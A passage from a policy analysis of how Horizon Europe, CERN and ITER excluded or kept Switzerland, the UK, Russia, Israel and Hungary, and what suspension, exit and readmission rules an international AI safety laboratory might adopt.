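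Scientists in both countries objected. In February 2022 Swiss and British research organisations and their European allies launched the Stick to Science campaign, which called for open scientific cooperation in Europe and the quick association of both countries. Swissinfo reported that Swiss and British research leaders also wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking her to keep politics out of science. According to Renda and colleagues, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, similarly warned in 2022 that the delay was already reducing researchers' confidence and that politicising science could harm both sides.

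The scientists' best argument is that exclusion also hurts the side that imposes it. Detlef Günther, then vice-president for research at ETH Zurich, told Science|Business that the competition would lose status if the best applicants could not enter. The EU also loses the excluded country's payments, so it has fewer grants to award. Researchers suffer most directly, though they have little power over immigration law or customs checks.

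But exclusion can benefit some universities and researchers in the EU. Cavallaro and Lepori's comparison universities gained projects as British universities lost them. Günther said that many people on the continent privately expected ERC grants to become easier to win without Oxford and Cambridge. European universities publicly supported both countries' return, but some of their staff stood to benefit from a delay.

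The campaigners' demand to separate science from politics also goes too far. Governments pay for these programmes and decide who joins them, partly for political reasons. Switzerland and the United Kingdom wanted to benefit from those decisions, so they could hardly claim that politics had no place in them. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that a dispute should affect research only when it concerns something the research needs, such as the movement of staff or the protection of secrets.

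That rule would suit an AI safety laboratory. Its members could reasonably exclude a country that refused to prosecute people for stealing model weights. They should not exclude one over a dispute about fish or steel, because they would lose its test results and warnings about dangerous models for a small advantage in an unrelated negotiation.

### Did the pressure change either government's policy?

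The Swiss decision of December 2016 is the best evidence that the pressure worked. Parliament avoided the quotas that voters had backed, and full access returned within weeks. Günther recalled "a really huge effort" to make politicians find a solution. However, Parliament would probably have looked for a compromise even if Swiss scientists had kept their access to EU grants, because more than research was at stake. Quotas would have broken the agreement on the movement of people, and the EU could have responded by ending Switzerland's other 1999 agreements, including those that help Swiss companies sell to the single market.

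After the second exclusion, Switzerland stayed out for four years and negotiated a different package of agreements, known as Bilaterals III, instead of accepting the treaty it had rejected. The Swiss government had one more reason to negotiate because it wanted to rejoin Horizon Europe, but replacement funding had made the wait tolerable. The organisations SERI interviewed called the exclusion manageable for that reason, although they agreed that a longer one would be dangerous. A government that replaces its scientists' lost funding therefore also reduces the pressure on itself to settle.

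Research seems to have played a small part in the change in British policy on Northern Ireland. The British government held out for more than two years, and by the time it settled it had a new prime minister who wanted better relations with the EU. The Windsor Framework was also a compromise, in which the EU accepted fewer checks. The government then showed little urgency about rejoining Horizon, bargaining over its payments for another six months and publishing plans for Pioneer, a national programme it could use if the talks failed.

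Swiss researchers still cannot be sure the matter is closed. economiesuisse (2026), the Swiss business federation, wrote in June that Bilaterals III was crucial to a stable association. After the Swiss return, Times Higher Education's *Is the European horizon now clear for Swiss researchers?* asked whether voters could still upend the deal. A research group in Lausanne choosing partners for 2028 has to consider that possibility, and so do the partners it invites.

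## What happened when war and human rights led to calls for exclusion?

Switzerland and the United Kingdom lost access over immigration and customs checks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and Israel's war in Gaza raised the harder question of whether to keep doing science with a country whose government is accused of grave breaches of international law. The EU cut off most Russian organisations within weeks, CERN took almost three years to cut ties with Russian institutes, and ITER kept Russia as a member. A much milder proposal to bar Israeli start-ups from one EU fund never won enough votes.

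These arguments are partly about what membership means. Renda and colleagues note that people increasingly see association as a sign of shared values. If so, letting a country stay associated can look like approval of its government, even when the research is on a subject such as crop disease.

### Russia and Belarus in EU programmes

Russia was not associated to Horizon Europe, so the European Commission had no association agreement to suspend. In early March 2022 it stopped signing grant agreements with Russian organisations and suspended payments to those already in projects.

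EU governments went further in April, when their fifth package of sanctions banned EU and national programmes from supporting any organisation in Russia that was under public control or more than half publicly owned. The state runs most large Russian universities and institutes, so the ban covered most of Russian science. There were several exceptions, including exchanges of individuals and cooperation under the ITER agreement.

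Horizon Europe's 2023–2024 work programme extended the exclusion to all organisations in Russia, Belarus and the parts of Ukraine outside Ukrainian government control. Unless the Commission made an exception, they could not join a project in any role, even at their own expense and even if no sanctions applied to them. This is why Belarus can appear on the EU's list of countries eligible for automatic funding while its institutes receive no funding.

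### CERN's slow separation

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, but its institutes had long worked on the laboratory's experiments under a cooperation agreement. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* also reports that exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus were effectively suspended. CERN scientists left the scientific committees of institutes in both countries, and scientists from those institutes left CERN's committees.

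The agreements with Russia and Belarus stayed in force. Each ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave written notice at least six months before it expired. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to let both lapse in 2024, but would watch events in Ukraine and could still change its mind. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, described this as "leaving the door ajar" for later collaboration, Courthouse News reported. The Council confirmed the decision in December 2023. According to CERN (2023), cooperation with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November.

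Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes therefore had more than two years' warning that they would probably have to leave or find another employer. Students could finish their theses, and teams could hand over equipment that only they knew how to run. But Russian state institutes kept working at CERN for two years and nine months after the invasion, which many Ukrainian physicists must have found hard to accept. Ukraine was an associate member, so it had no vote on the matter.

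A separate dispute over publishing joint results delayed journal articles for about a year, because some physicists refused to put their names beside those of Russian state institutes. Physics Today (2024) reports that the experimental teams agreed in spring 2023 to leave the institutes' names out of their author lists. Under this compromise, the people who had done the work still received public credit, but the institutes did not.

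### The exception near Moscow

CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental organisation in Dubna, north of Moscow. Their agreement was due to expire in January 2025, but the CERN Council chose not to end it. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that JINR still takes part in CERN's activities, subject to the restrictions that the Council placed on it in March 2022.

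The voting rule favoured renewal. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), a Council paper on JINR, gives the rule as a simple majority of member states present and voting. CERN had 23 member states at the time, so 12 votes would have been enough if all of them voted. But the agreement renewed automatically unless a majority voted to end it, so the governments that wanted to keep it did not need a majority.

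A reasonable argument for treating JINR differently is that cutting it off would have punished its other member states, such as Armenia and Kazakhstan, for a war they did not start. But JINR is on Russian territory and Russia pays most of its budget. The exception also meant, oddly, that a Russian physicist employed in Dubna could keep working with CERN while a colleague at a Moscow university, perhaps on the same experiment and with the same opinion of the war, could not. The distinction is legally clear, but it has little to do with who is responsible for the invasion.

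### Why ITER kept Russia

Russia is one of ITER's seven members, and the ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member. Changing the agreement would have needed the consent of Russia itself, and of China and India, which did not join the Western sanctions.

ITER also needed Russian parts. A Russian shipyard had built one of the six ring-shaped magnets that help to hold the hot fuel in place. The magnet left St Petersburg in November 2022 and arrived in southern France in February 2023, nearly a year after the invasion. If the other members had refused it, they would have had to order a replacement and wait years for it. The EU made an exception for ITER in its sanctions, which suggests that governments understood this.

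CERN depended much less on Russia. Russian institutes had supplied equipment and expertise, but the other teams could take over most of the work given time. An AI safety laboratory could end up in either position. If one member supplied most of its chips, or was home to the company that lent its best model, the others might be unable to suspend that member, whatever it did.

### The proposal to suspend Israel

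Israel has an agreement that covers all of Horizon Europe and rests on a wider treaty with the EU. Article 2 of the treaty makes respect for human rights and democratic principles an "essential element" of the relationship. On 23 June 2025 the EU's foreign policy chief gave governments a review that found indications that Israel was breaching Article 2. Five weeks later the Commission proposed partially suspending Israel's participation in Horizon Europe.

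The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the partial suspension of the Agreement* (2025) relies on Article 79 of the same treaty. If one side fails to meet an obligation, the other may take appropriate measures, without further consultation in cases of special urgency. It must give priority to the measures that least disturb the agreement. The Commission read this article together with the general rule in international law that a party may suspend a treaty after the other side materially breaches it. Under the EU's treaties, the decision then belonged to the Council, where the member governments vote.

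The draft decision treats the breach as a fact, although the June review found only "indications" of one. The Commission had serious evidence, including UN reports that 90% of households in Gaza faced severe water insecurity and that almost the whole population was at risk of famine. But no court or independent panel had to confirm the finding before governments acted on it, so governments could argue about the evidence and the penalty at the same time.

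Under the penalty, Israeli companies would lose only the right to apply to the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which gives grants and investment to small companies whose technology is nearly ready to sell. Companies with existing agreements would keep their money, and the ban would begin 30 days after formal notice. Israeli universities and researchers in joint projects would not be affected. Chemistry World reported that the Commission was concerned with technologies that might also have military uses, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI.

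*EU fails to agree Israeli suspension from research fund over Gaza* (Murray and de la Baume, 2025) valued the lost grants and investment at EUR 200 million. For comparison, Israeli researchers and companies won about EUR 1.8 billion from the EU's research programmes between 2014 and 2020. Belga News Agency's *EU proposes suspending funding for Israeli start-ups* called the proposal one of the more restrained options, since the Commission had also discussed export bans and changes to visa policy.

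COGERIL's *EU Commission proposes partial suspension of Israel’s association to Horizon Europe* quotes the Commission's description of the measure as "targeted and reversible". The Council could have reversed it, but the draft set no end date and named no steps that Israel would have to take, beyond the general aim of ending the violations. It also left any adjustment of Israel's payments to the programme's regular correction mechanism, so Israel would have kept paying for a fund closed to its companies and might have recovered some of the money later.

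### How the vote failed

The proposal needed a qualified majority, which means the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ambassadors discussed it on 29 July 2025. According to Murray and de la Baume, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain supported it, while Bulgaria, Czechia and Hungary opposed any action. Germany and Italy asked for more time. Eunews counted at least a dozen governments in favour.

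Being undecided has the same effect as refusing in this kind of vote, so Germany and Italy could stop the proposal without opposing it. Together with the three opponents, they have about 38% of the EU's population, so even if every other government had voted yes, support would have reached only about 62%. Adding Italy would have raised it to about 75%, and adding Germany instead would have raised it to about 81%, so the Commission needed just one of them.

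Neither changed its position in the weeks that followed, and a ceasefire in October 2025 made further action less likely. By December 2026 the Council had still not adopted the suspension. In June the EU had also failed to agree on sanctions against a single Israeli minister, which needed every government's consent (Euronews, *EU fails to reach agreement on sanctioning Israel's Ben Gvir*, 2026). On 24 November members of the European Parliament were still demanding an end to the EU's agreement with Israel, though one of them, Cecilia Strada, said the debate was more like an obituary (Magenta, *Gaza torna in plenaria*, 2026).

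### Arguments for and against

Supporters of suspension based their case mainly on the treaty. Israel had accepted human rights as an essential element of it, and the EU's own review pointed to a breach. Supporters argued that the clause would be hard to take seriously if even this had no consequences. They also doubted that talking would help. Israel had agreed to let in substantially more food and medicine, but EU officials could not verify how much had arrived because Israel had not let them into Gaza. Several of these governments thought the proposal too weak and wanted trade measures as well.

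Germany preferred to continue the dialogue, and some evidence supported this. The Commission itself acknowledged that diplomacy had got more trucks and crossing points working and had contributed to a humanitarian pause that Israel announced on 27 July. Other opponents, such as the European Jewish Press, accused the Commission of giving in to pressure from Spain and Ireland just as Israel was increasing aid. Opponents could also argue that the founders of a medical start-up in Haifa have no control over how many trucks enter Gaza.

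The threat of suspension seems to have been helping the dialogue, which weakens the dialogue argument. Ynetnews' *Israel has not been eliminated from the world's largest research program* reported that Israel was considering European supervision on the ground to avoid suspension. Once Germany and Italy had put off the vote, Israel had less reason to offer supervision. The argument about start-ups is stronger. The best answer to it is that the Accelerator funds technology close to the market, some of it with military uses, so the EU had a reason to stop funding these companies even if they were not to blame for the war.

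Universities disagree with one another too. In November 2026 about 55 European universities asked the Commission to suspend Israel, according to the Palestinian outlet PNN, while The University Times' *Irish, UK Universities Call on EU to Further Horizon Europe* (2026) reported support for a programme that includes Israeli institutions. Acting alone is difficult, because a university that wants to avoid one partner may have to give up the whole project. Maggiore, Maltepioti and Lázaro (2026) found in *Revealed* that dozens of universities had pledged to stop or suspend ties with Israeli institutions, but that many of them were now in new Horizon Europe projects with those institutions.

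### The next programme changes the default

Israel's agreement covers only the current programme, so Israel will need new terms for 2028. Governments that want to exclude it now have to assemble a majority, but in 2028 it will be left out unless there is agreement to admit it. Under an earlier protocol, the Commission, which proposed the suspension, negotiates the detailed terms of each programme with Israel.

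*‘BDS’s biggest victory ever’* (Eichner, 2026) reports that draft rules for 2028–2034 would make participation by non-EU countries conditional on respect for human rights, international law, gender equality and the 1948 Genocide Convention. Israeli officials suspect that the clause was written with Israel in mind, and their diplomats have been lobbying to amend or remove it. Eichner also cites a report by the heads of Israel's universities that found a 150% rise in attempts to exclude the country from Horizon Europe.

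The European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on the programme on 10 November (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*, 2026). Member governments must still agree to the final rules. A general clause would at least apply to every partner, including Egypt and Türkiye, as well as Israel. But it would settle little unless the rules also specified who decides whether a partner has breached it. If the Council decided by qualified majority, Germany and Italy could delay a decision as they did in 2025.

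### Hungary, a case inside the EU

The EU has also excluded universities in one of its own member states. On 15 December 2022 the Council barred EU bodies from making new grants to Hungary's public-interest trusts and the institutions they run. Science|Business reports that Viktor Orbán's government had created the trusts to manage many universities, and that their board members had close links to the government, were appointed for life and faced little oversight. The ban affected Corvinus, Debrecen and Semmelweis universities, among others, but existing grants continued.

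The Council acted under a regulation that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law, and it also suspended about EUR 6.3 billion in regional funding. Hungary changed its law in December 2024, but the Commission found that conflicts of interest remained on the boards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The deadlock ended only after Péter Magyar replaced Orbán in 2026. The new government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, and the Council lifted the restrictions in October, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that participation could resume in spring 2027, once the two sides conclude the necessary agreements.

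The Hungarian measure was clearly connected to research money, because the boards that worried the EU controlled the universities that received it. It also had a clear remedy, which was to reform or abolish the trusts. Semmelweis University challenged the ban in the EU's General Court. Even so, in more than three years the ban did not persuade Orbán's government to make sufficient changes, and researchers who had never chosen their boards missed most of a seven-year programme.

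### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | What exclusion required | Who lost access | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, EU programmes | A Commission decision, then sanctions agreed by all EU governments | Public bodies, later all organisations | Excluded since 2022 |
| Russia, CERN | Notice before a five-year agreement renewed | Russian institutes | Cooperation ended in November 2024 |
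| JINR, CERN | A majority vote to give notice | Nobody, though restrictions apply | Still takes part |
| Russia, ITER | A change to the treaty | Nobody | Still a member |
| Israel, EU programme | A qualified majority to suspend an agreement | Start-ups, under the proposal | Still associated |
| Hungary, EU programmes | A qualified majority under a budget regulation | Universities run by trusts | Ban lifted, access expected in 2027 |

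EU sanctions on Russia needed the support of all 27 governments and passed, while the proposal on Israel needed only 15 and failed, so the strictness of the voting rule does not explain these results by itself. Governments broadly agreed about Russia, which had invaded a neighbour of several EU members and seemed to threaten them too. They did not agree about Israel, which had gone to war after Hamas attacked it in October 2023. The voting rule matters most when governments are divided, because almost any rule will let them act when they agree.

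Where opinion was divided, the outcome depended heavily on what would happen by default. JINR stayed because its agreement renewed automatically, and Israel stayed because its agreement ran to the end of the programme. Switzerland, which nobody accused of violating human rights, lost access because its agreement had expired. This is perverse, because a country's protection from exclusion then depends less on its conduct than on when its agreement expires.

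A formal agreement also protected participants. Russian organisations in Horizon projects had only their individual grant agreements, and the Commission ended the participation of public bodies while projects were still running. Israel had a formal agreement, so the Commission had to cite a treaty breach, choose the least disruptive measure and leave existing grants in place. Countries that pay for membership of an AI laboratory will reasonably expect at least this much protection.

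Critics fairly complain that the EU was inconsistent. The Commission stated in a formal legal proposal that Israel was violating human rights and humanitarian law, but this had no consequences in the research programme. The differences between the two wars may explain why governments treated Russia and Israel differently, but not why a breach of an "essential element" should have no effect.

If an AI safety laboratory promised to exclude every government that committed serious human rights abuses, it could hardly admit China, and some members would want to apply the test to the United States. Founders who want wide membership will probably have to choose a narrower test, such as whether a government has attacked another member or misused the laboratory's research, and accept that they will sometimes work with governments they find repugnant. They could apply a narrow test consistently, which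 is better than using a broad one only against countries with few allies.

### Researchers who oppose their governments

Within days of the invasion, several thousand Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against it. The Russian Union of Rectors, which represents university heads, publicly supported the war. Excluding institutions treats the letter's signatories and the rectors the same way.

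CERN tried to reduce this unfairness by applying its measures to Russian and Belarusian institutes, not to Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere. A Russian physicist at a German university could stay, and one at a Moscow institute could return by finding a job abroad. The EU's exception for exchanges of individuals had a similar purpose. Such rules are much fairer than a ban based on passports, like the American order of June 2026.

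Exceptions for scientists who move abroad help only some people. Experienced physicists with friends at foreign universities can move fairly easily, but a doctoral student or a technician with elderly parents may be unable to. Those who stay in Russia cannot safely prove that they deserve an exception. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to discredit its army, so requiring scientists to condemn the war before admitting them would have meant asking them to risk prison.

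An AI laboratory would still need to check individual researchers for security risks, but it should not test anyone's political opinions. If the laboratory suspended a country, it could offer that country's researchers short fellowships on work it already planned to publish. This would cost little, give them time to find permanent posts elsewhere, and keep their expertise from going entirely to the government that the other members were trying to restrain.

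## What rules should govern suspension, exit and return?

A country can leave a shared programme by choice, or it can lose its place because the other side suspends or expels it or because its agreement runs out. The British and Swiss agreements with the EU allow fairly quick suspension on narrow grounds. CERN can expel a member but has almost no lesser penalty, and ITER can neither suspend nor expel one. An AI safety laboratory would need penalties short of expulsion, because most breaches will not be serious enough to justify it.

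### The rules for Horizon Europe, CERN and ITER

| Participant | Main grounds for losing rights | Who decides | Notice | Running projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom in EU programmes | Non-payment, or new entry rules or fees that disrupt a programme | The EU | 45 days | Signed grants continue |
| Switzerland in EU programmes | Non-payment, or obstacles for people who move there to take part | The EU | For non-payment, about six weeks from a reminder | Signed grants continue |
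| CERN member | Failure to meet its obligations | Two-thirds of all members | None specified | No specific rule |
| ITER member | None | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The British and Swiss agreements set no majority for suspension, so the EU's own rules determine how many governments must agree.

Under the trade agreement published by the Council of the EU, the EU must tell the joint committee why it intends to suspend the United Kingdom and from which programmes. The committee must meet during the 45-day notice period and can agree a way to avoid suspension. If it does not, British organisations cannot win new grants once the period ends. Teams that the EU has already chosen also lose their grants unless they signed their grant agreements before the suspension began.

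Once the British government thinks it has solved the problem, it can ask the EU to lift the suspension, and the EU then has 30 days to assess the evidence. If the suspension lasts a year, the EU must either propose new terms or end British participation. The United Kingdom would therefore have about 15 months between the first notice and the end of its participation.

Switzerland has less time to pay. If its failure to pay seriously threatens a programme, the EU can suspend Swiss participation about six weeks after sending a reminder, according to the text published by the Swiss Confederation. After six more months, the EU can end that participation. These time limits give Switzerland only partial protection, because either side can end the whole agreement with six months' notice and without giving a reason.

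Under CERN's Convention, expelling a member requires the votes of two-thirds of all members, currently 17 of 25. The only lesser penalty is the loss of voting rights for large unpaid contributions. A member that pays on time but breaks another obligation can therefore be expelled but not given a lesser penalty. Members can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which they give notice, so a government that gave notice in January 2027 would stay a member until the end of 2028.

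ITER's members have much less freedom to leave. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), no member could give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the EU, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it also owes its share of the dismantling cost.

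### Keeping other disputes out

The British agreement limits retaliation across areas of cooperation. If the United Kingdom broke its fishing commitments and ignored an arbitration ruling, the EU could suspend some of its trade obligations in response, but not British participation in research. Research is also protected if the United Kingdom ignores a ruling under an earlier agreement, such as the one on Northern Ireland. This protection did not help British scientists in 2021, because the EU was declining to start their participation, not suspending it.

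The Swiss government's *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes* (2025) describes the research agreement as part of a wider package. The agreement applies only provisionally, and Switzerland's participation in EU research will end if it has not approved a list of other agreements by 31 December 2028, even if it has broken no rule. Those agreements cover subjects including air transport, farm products and the movement of people. Swiss teams could finish projects that the EU had already agreed to fund, but Switzerland would lose the usual adjustments to its payments.

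An AI laboratory should copy the British protection and extend it to admission and renewal, which it did not cover for the United Kingdom. The laboratory should not copy the reverse protection, which stops the EU from suspending trade obligations over a breach of the rules on research programmes. That protection is reasonable when a typical breach is an unpaid bill. But a member that stole a frontier model's weights could gain far more than it would lose through suspension, so the other members should be free to respond with trade measures.

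### Graded sanctions

Petropoulos and colleagues argue that international institutions often lack clear rules for disciplining their members. Under their plan, the laboratory could suspend a member's voting rights and restrict its access to sensitive technology. It could expel a member only for serious breaches, such as transferring technology without permission or deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission.

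The first penalty should match the breach. Members are more likely to enforce a rule if the first penalty is mild, such as the loss of voting rights. But taking away votes first would be a mistake when the problem is security, because a government suspected of copying model weights could go on copying them after losing its vote.

| Breach | First response | If it continues or investigators confirm it |
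|---|---|---|
| Unpaid contributions | Loss of votes | Loss of computing time, then expulsion |
| Suspected theft of weights or secret tests | Immediate loss of access to sensitive work | Expulsion |
| Interference with staff or with machines the member hosts | Formal demand to stop within 30 days | Loss of votes and access, then expulsion |

A government could exploit a graded system by breaking a rule, stopping when it received a penalty, and starting again a year later. To prevent this, the founders could start the penalty for a repeated breach at the level the previous penalty had reached. They should also define obstruction to include refusing visas to the laboratory's inspectors, but not voting against publishing a report, which is a member's right.

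### Conduct in the laboratory, or war and human rights too?

The simplest rule would suspend members only for their conduct within the laboratory, such as failing to pay or breaking the security rules. Officials can check both without judging a country's foreign policy. But if one member invaded another, the invader would keep its seat as long as it paid its share and followed the security rules. The invaded country would be helping to fund machines that the invader's scientists used, and could stop only by leaving, which would punish the victim.

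The founders could add human rights and international law to the grounds for suspension. The trade agreement published by the Council of the EU has a similar clause. Either side can suspend all or part of the agreement if the other seriously fails to respect democracy, the rule of law or human rights, or its commitments on climate change and weapons of mass destruction. The failure must be exceptional enough to threaten peace and security or have international repercussions. Before suspending, the two sides must spend up to 30 days looking for a solution, and any response must be proportionate.

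That threshold is sensibly high, but the side making the accusation decides whether the other has crossed it. In a laboratory with ten members, two countries at war could each accuse the other, and the other eight would probably side with their allies. Broad grounds for suspension could also keep members arguing over events that have nothing to do with AI.

The best compromise is probably to add only one ground for suspension unrelated to the laboratory's own work, an armed attack on another member. A member that objects to another government's domestic conduct should be able to decline a joint project with it without leaving the laboratory, much as CERN's members can decline optional programmes.

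### Who votes, and who establishes the facts?

CERN's Convention does not stop a member from voting on its own expulsion. Even if that member stays away, expulsion still requires the votes of two-thirds of all members. This makes little difference at CERN, where expulsion takes 17 votes and would take 16 if the accused member were not counted. But in a laboratory with five members, the same rule would require the votes of all four other members, so a single ally could protect a country that had stolen model weights.

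If the rule left out the accused member, three of the other four could suspend it, but a group could then remove its opponents one at a time. After the first suspension, only three members could vote on a second, and two of them would be enough. The founders can prevent this by also requiring a majority of the original membership for every suspension, so that in this example at least three members would always have to agree.

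Even a fair vote can uphold a false accusation. The three-member arbitration tribunal in the British agreement is a useful model for checking whether an accusation is true. If the two sides cannot agree on the tribunal, each appoints one arbitrator from its own list, and the chair comes from a list of people who are nationals of neither side. Serving government officials cannot be on the lists. The tribunal must assess the facts objectively, and its rulings are binding. It normally rules within 130 days, or 65 in urgent cases.

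An AI laboratory could ask a similar panel to investigate before members voted on a long suspension. The panel would need computer security experts as well as lawyers, since it might have to decide whether a large overnight data transfer was theft or a badly planned backup.

Even 65 days is too long if somebody is copying a model. The laboratory's director should be able to cut off a member's access to sensitive material immediately for 30 days, with extensions only if the panel finds reasonable grounds for suspicion. Expulsion should require much stronger proof. The director could misuse the power to suspend access to please the largest contributors, so the member should keep its votes during the investigation and recover any computing time it lost if the panel clears it.

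Secret evidence is harder to deal with. One member's intelligence service may know that another member stole a model but refuse to reveal how it found out. The panel could appoint a cleared investigator to examine the evidence in private. If the intelligence service refuses that too, the laboratory may have to keep the suspected member away from its most sensitive models without expelling it. This would frustrate both governments, but expelling a country on evidence only the accuser has seen would make every other member's place less secure.

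### Staff and running projects

EU programmes protect signed grants because stopping a project halfway wastes money and punishes partners in other countries. For similar reasons, a laboratory whose members suspend a country should let staff from that country keep their jobs and salaries. CERN and ITER both forbid their staff to take instructions from any government, so employees do not represent their home countries.

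Researchers who keep their jobs after their government is suspended should not always keep their access to models. A grant pays for work that a team has already described, but access to a model lets a researcher copy something new every day. If a suspended government could put pressure on an engineer, the laboratory should consider moving her to work that it plans to publish. Some researchers will reasonably feel that they have lost the best part of their job through no fault of their own, so the laboratory should decide each case individually and let them appeal.

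Seconded staff, who work at the laboratory while their government employs them, are in a weaker position because that government can stop paying them or order them home. The laboratory could offer them temporary contracts. In March 2022, CERN stopped granting association contracts to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes but did not immediately remove those who already had one. An AI laboratory could similarly refuse new visitors from a suspended country but let existing visitors finish their less sensitive work.

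### Money during suspension and after exit

The United Kingdom and Switzerland would pay less if they missed competitions during a suspension, even if they had caused it by not paying. This is fair in that they would not be paying for grants they could not win. But a laboratory's costs do not fall when it suspends a member. Suppose a country owes EUR 50 million a year and the other members suspend it for six months. A full refund for those six months would save it EUR 25 million, which the members that had followed the rules would have to cover.

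A government that is refused any refund is unlikely to keep paying for a laboratory it cannot use. The founders could require a suspended member to keep paying its share of fixed costs, such as salaries and buildings, and to put the rest of its contribution into a separate account. If the panel cleared the member, it would get the money in that account back. If the member refused to pay, the laboratory could record a debt with interest, and the country would have to settle it before returning. Switzerland already has to pay interest if it pays late, at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate, or at 3.5% if that rate is below zero.

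Countries that choose to leave should give at least a year's notice so that the others can adjust the budget. A departing government could use that year to copy whatever it can, so its access to the most sensitive models should end when it gives notice, even though it keeps paying. This would discourage governments from giving early warning, but it is safer than letting a departing country keep access to secrets.

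The United Kingdom can leave an EU programme early if the EU excludes British organisations from parts worth more than 10% of the programme's annual budget. An AI laboratory could give its members a similar right, but it would have to set the threshold higher, perhaps at a third of the budget, because security restrictions will keep some members out of important projects even when relations are good.

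### Data, weights and research results

Expelling a member cannot recover model weights it has already copied, so the laboratory should keep sensitive weights on machines it controls and let members use them there. The laboratory can still require a departing country to certify that it has deleted confidential files, because a false statement would at least be grounds for refusing to readmit that country.

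Departing members should also get back what they lent, such as private data from their hospitals or a test developed by their national AI safety institute. Researchers cannot remove all trace of that material, however, if they have already used it to develop something else. At ITER, a member that withdraws and those that remain keep their licences to use each other's inventions. Without this rule, a departing country could force the others to redesign a nearly finished reactor.

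An AI laboratory could apply the same rule to ordinary safety tests and software, but applying it to the most sensitive results would be dangerous. For example, a member expelled for misusing research should not keep a permanent right to a technique the laboratory had found for getting around a model's safeguards. Before anybody joins, the founders should therefore list the kinds of material that the right does not cover.

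### How a suspended country returns

A suspended government needs to know what it has to do to return. Under the simplest rule, in the Swiss agreement, suspension ends as soon as the EU confirms that it has received everything Switzerland owes. Swiss organisations can then enter new competitions and existing ones that are still open.

Security breaches and armed attacks need more complicated conditions. After a theft of weights, the laboratory might require the country to prosecute those responsible, rebuild its security and accept inspections for two years. A government could do all this and still intend to steal again, but if the other members could add conditions whenever the old ones were met, the country would have little reason to meet any of them. The founders should fix the conditions when they impose the suspension and let the independent panel decide whether the country has met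 them.

The rules should also cover what happens if nobody acts. Under the British agreement, a suspension continues until the EU lifts it or ends British participation. An AI laboratory could instead make each suspension expire after a year unless the members voted to renew it. But members would then have to repeat the same argument every year, and the offending country's allies might eventually tire of supporting its exclusion. Suspensions for stolen model weights should therefore last until the country meets the conditions for lifting them.

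An expelled country would find it hard to return under CERN's rules. Two-thirds of the members can expel a state, but all of them must agree to admit one, so a single government could keep a reformed country out indefinitely. CERN also charges new members a special contribution towards equipment that the others have already paid for. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN should readmit a country by the same majority that expelled it, and credit the country's earlier payments towards any such contribution.

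CERN's *Council rules of procedure* let two-thirds of all members grant a state observer status. An AI laboratory could similarly let a suspended member attend open meetings without a vote, which would keep the member's officials informed and make its return easier. Those officials would have to leave when the others discussed security or the suspension. Returning scientists would need time to catch up, since the laboratory might have replaced most of its models and tests while they were away. Renda and colleagues want the EU to make transition arrangements clear early in each programme. A laboratory could do the same, and its arrangements could include reserving some training and computing time for returning members.

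### Should excluded countries still receive warnings?

The body should send serious warnings to suspended members, members barred from a single project, and countries that never joined. An AI system that spreads through computer networks can reach a country whether or not it is a member or has paid its fees.

The founders should put this duty in a separate agreement that continues during suspension and after withdrawal. A partial precedent is the emergency service of Copernicus, the EU's satellite programme, which helps governments respond to disasters such as floods. The British protocol, in the version published on the legal website Lexaris, gives the United Kingdom full access to this service and provides for detailed rules on how suspension would affect it. An AI laboratory could go further and exempt warnings from suspension.

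The laboratory can usually leave out the details it would withhold from a barred member. If researchers find that a widely available model can take control of pumps at water treatment plants, every government should learn which control software is at risk and how to protect it, but not how the attack works or which plants were easiest to break into.

This division does not work for every danger. If a model has found an easier way to make a dangerous virus, announcing that the method exists could encourage somebody to look for it. The laboratory might instead advise every government to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, without explaining why. Officials would find unexplained advice harder to act on, and some might ignore it, but a full explanation could lead someone to make the virus.

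A country that received only warnings would still miss the tests, computing time and influence that members get, though some members will object that it should not get for free what others pay for. A more serious objection is that a warning could help an enemy. If one member's intelligence service were secretly using the flaw in the pumps, its government might not want the excluded country to learn of it. The laboratory should therefore send warnings by default, but let a member government stop one if it can persuade most of the others within a day.

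The laboratory also needs to receive warnings from excluded countries, because a dangerous incident might begin in one of them and its engineers would be the first to notice. The laboratory should give every country a technical contact who is available at all hours and does not answer to any foreign ministry. It should also keep export-controlled information out of its own warnings, because a single member's law could otherwise block them.

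### A trade dispute with a host country

Suppose ten countries run a laboratory with a budget of EUR 500 million and 100 million GPU-hours a year. One of them pays 15% of the budget (EUR 75 million) and hosts a third of the machines. Its researchers use 15 million hours, spread across all the sites. It has broken none of the laboratory's rules, but the other nine members then impose tariffs on its cars, and it responds with tariffs of its own.

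If membership ran for seven years at a time, as association to Horizon Europe does, the dispute would have no formal effect until the term ended, when either side could refuse to sign a new agreement. The nine would lose the host's money and a third of the computing time, and the host's scientists would lose their colleagues and the models at the other sites. Each side would be tempted to wait for the other to give in. The uncertainty would cause harm much earlier, because nobody would want to begin a three-year project at a site that might close in two.

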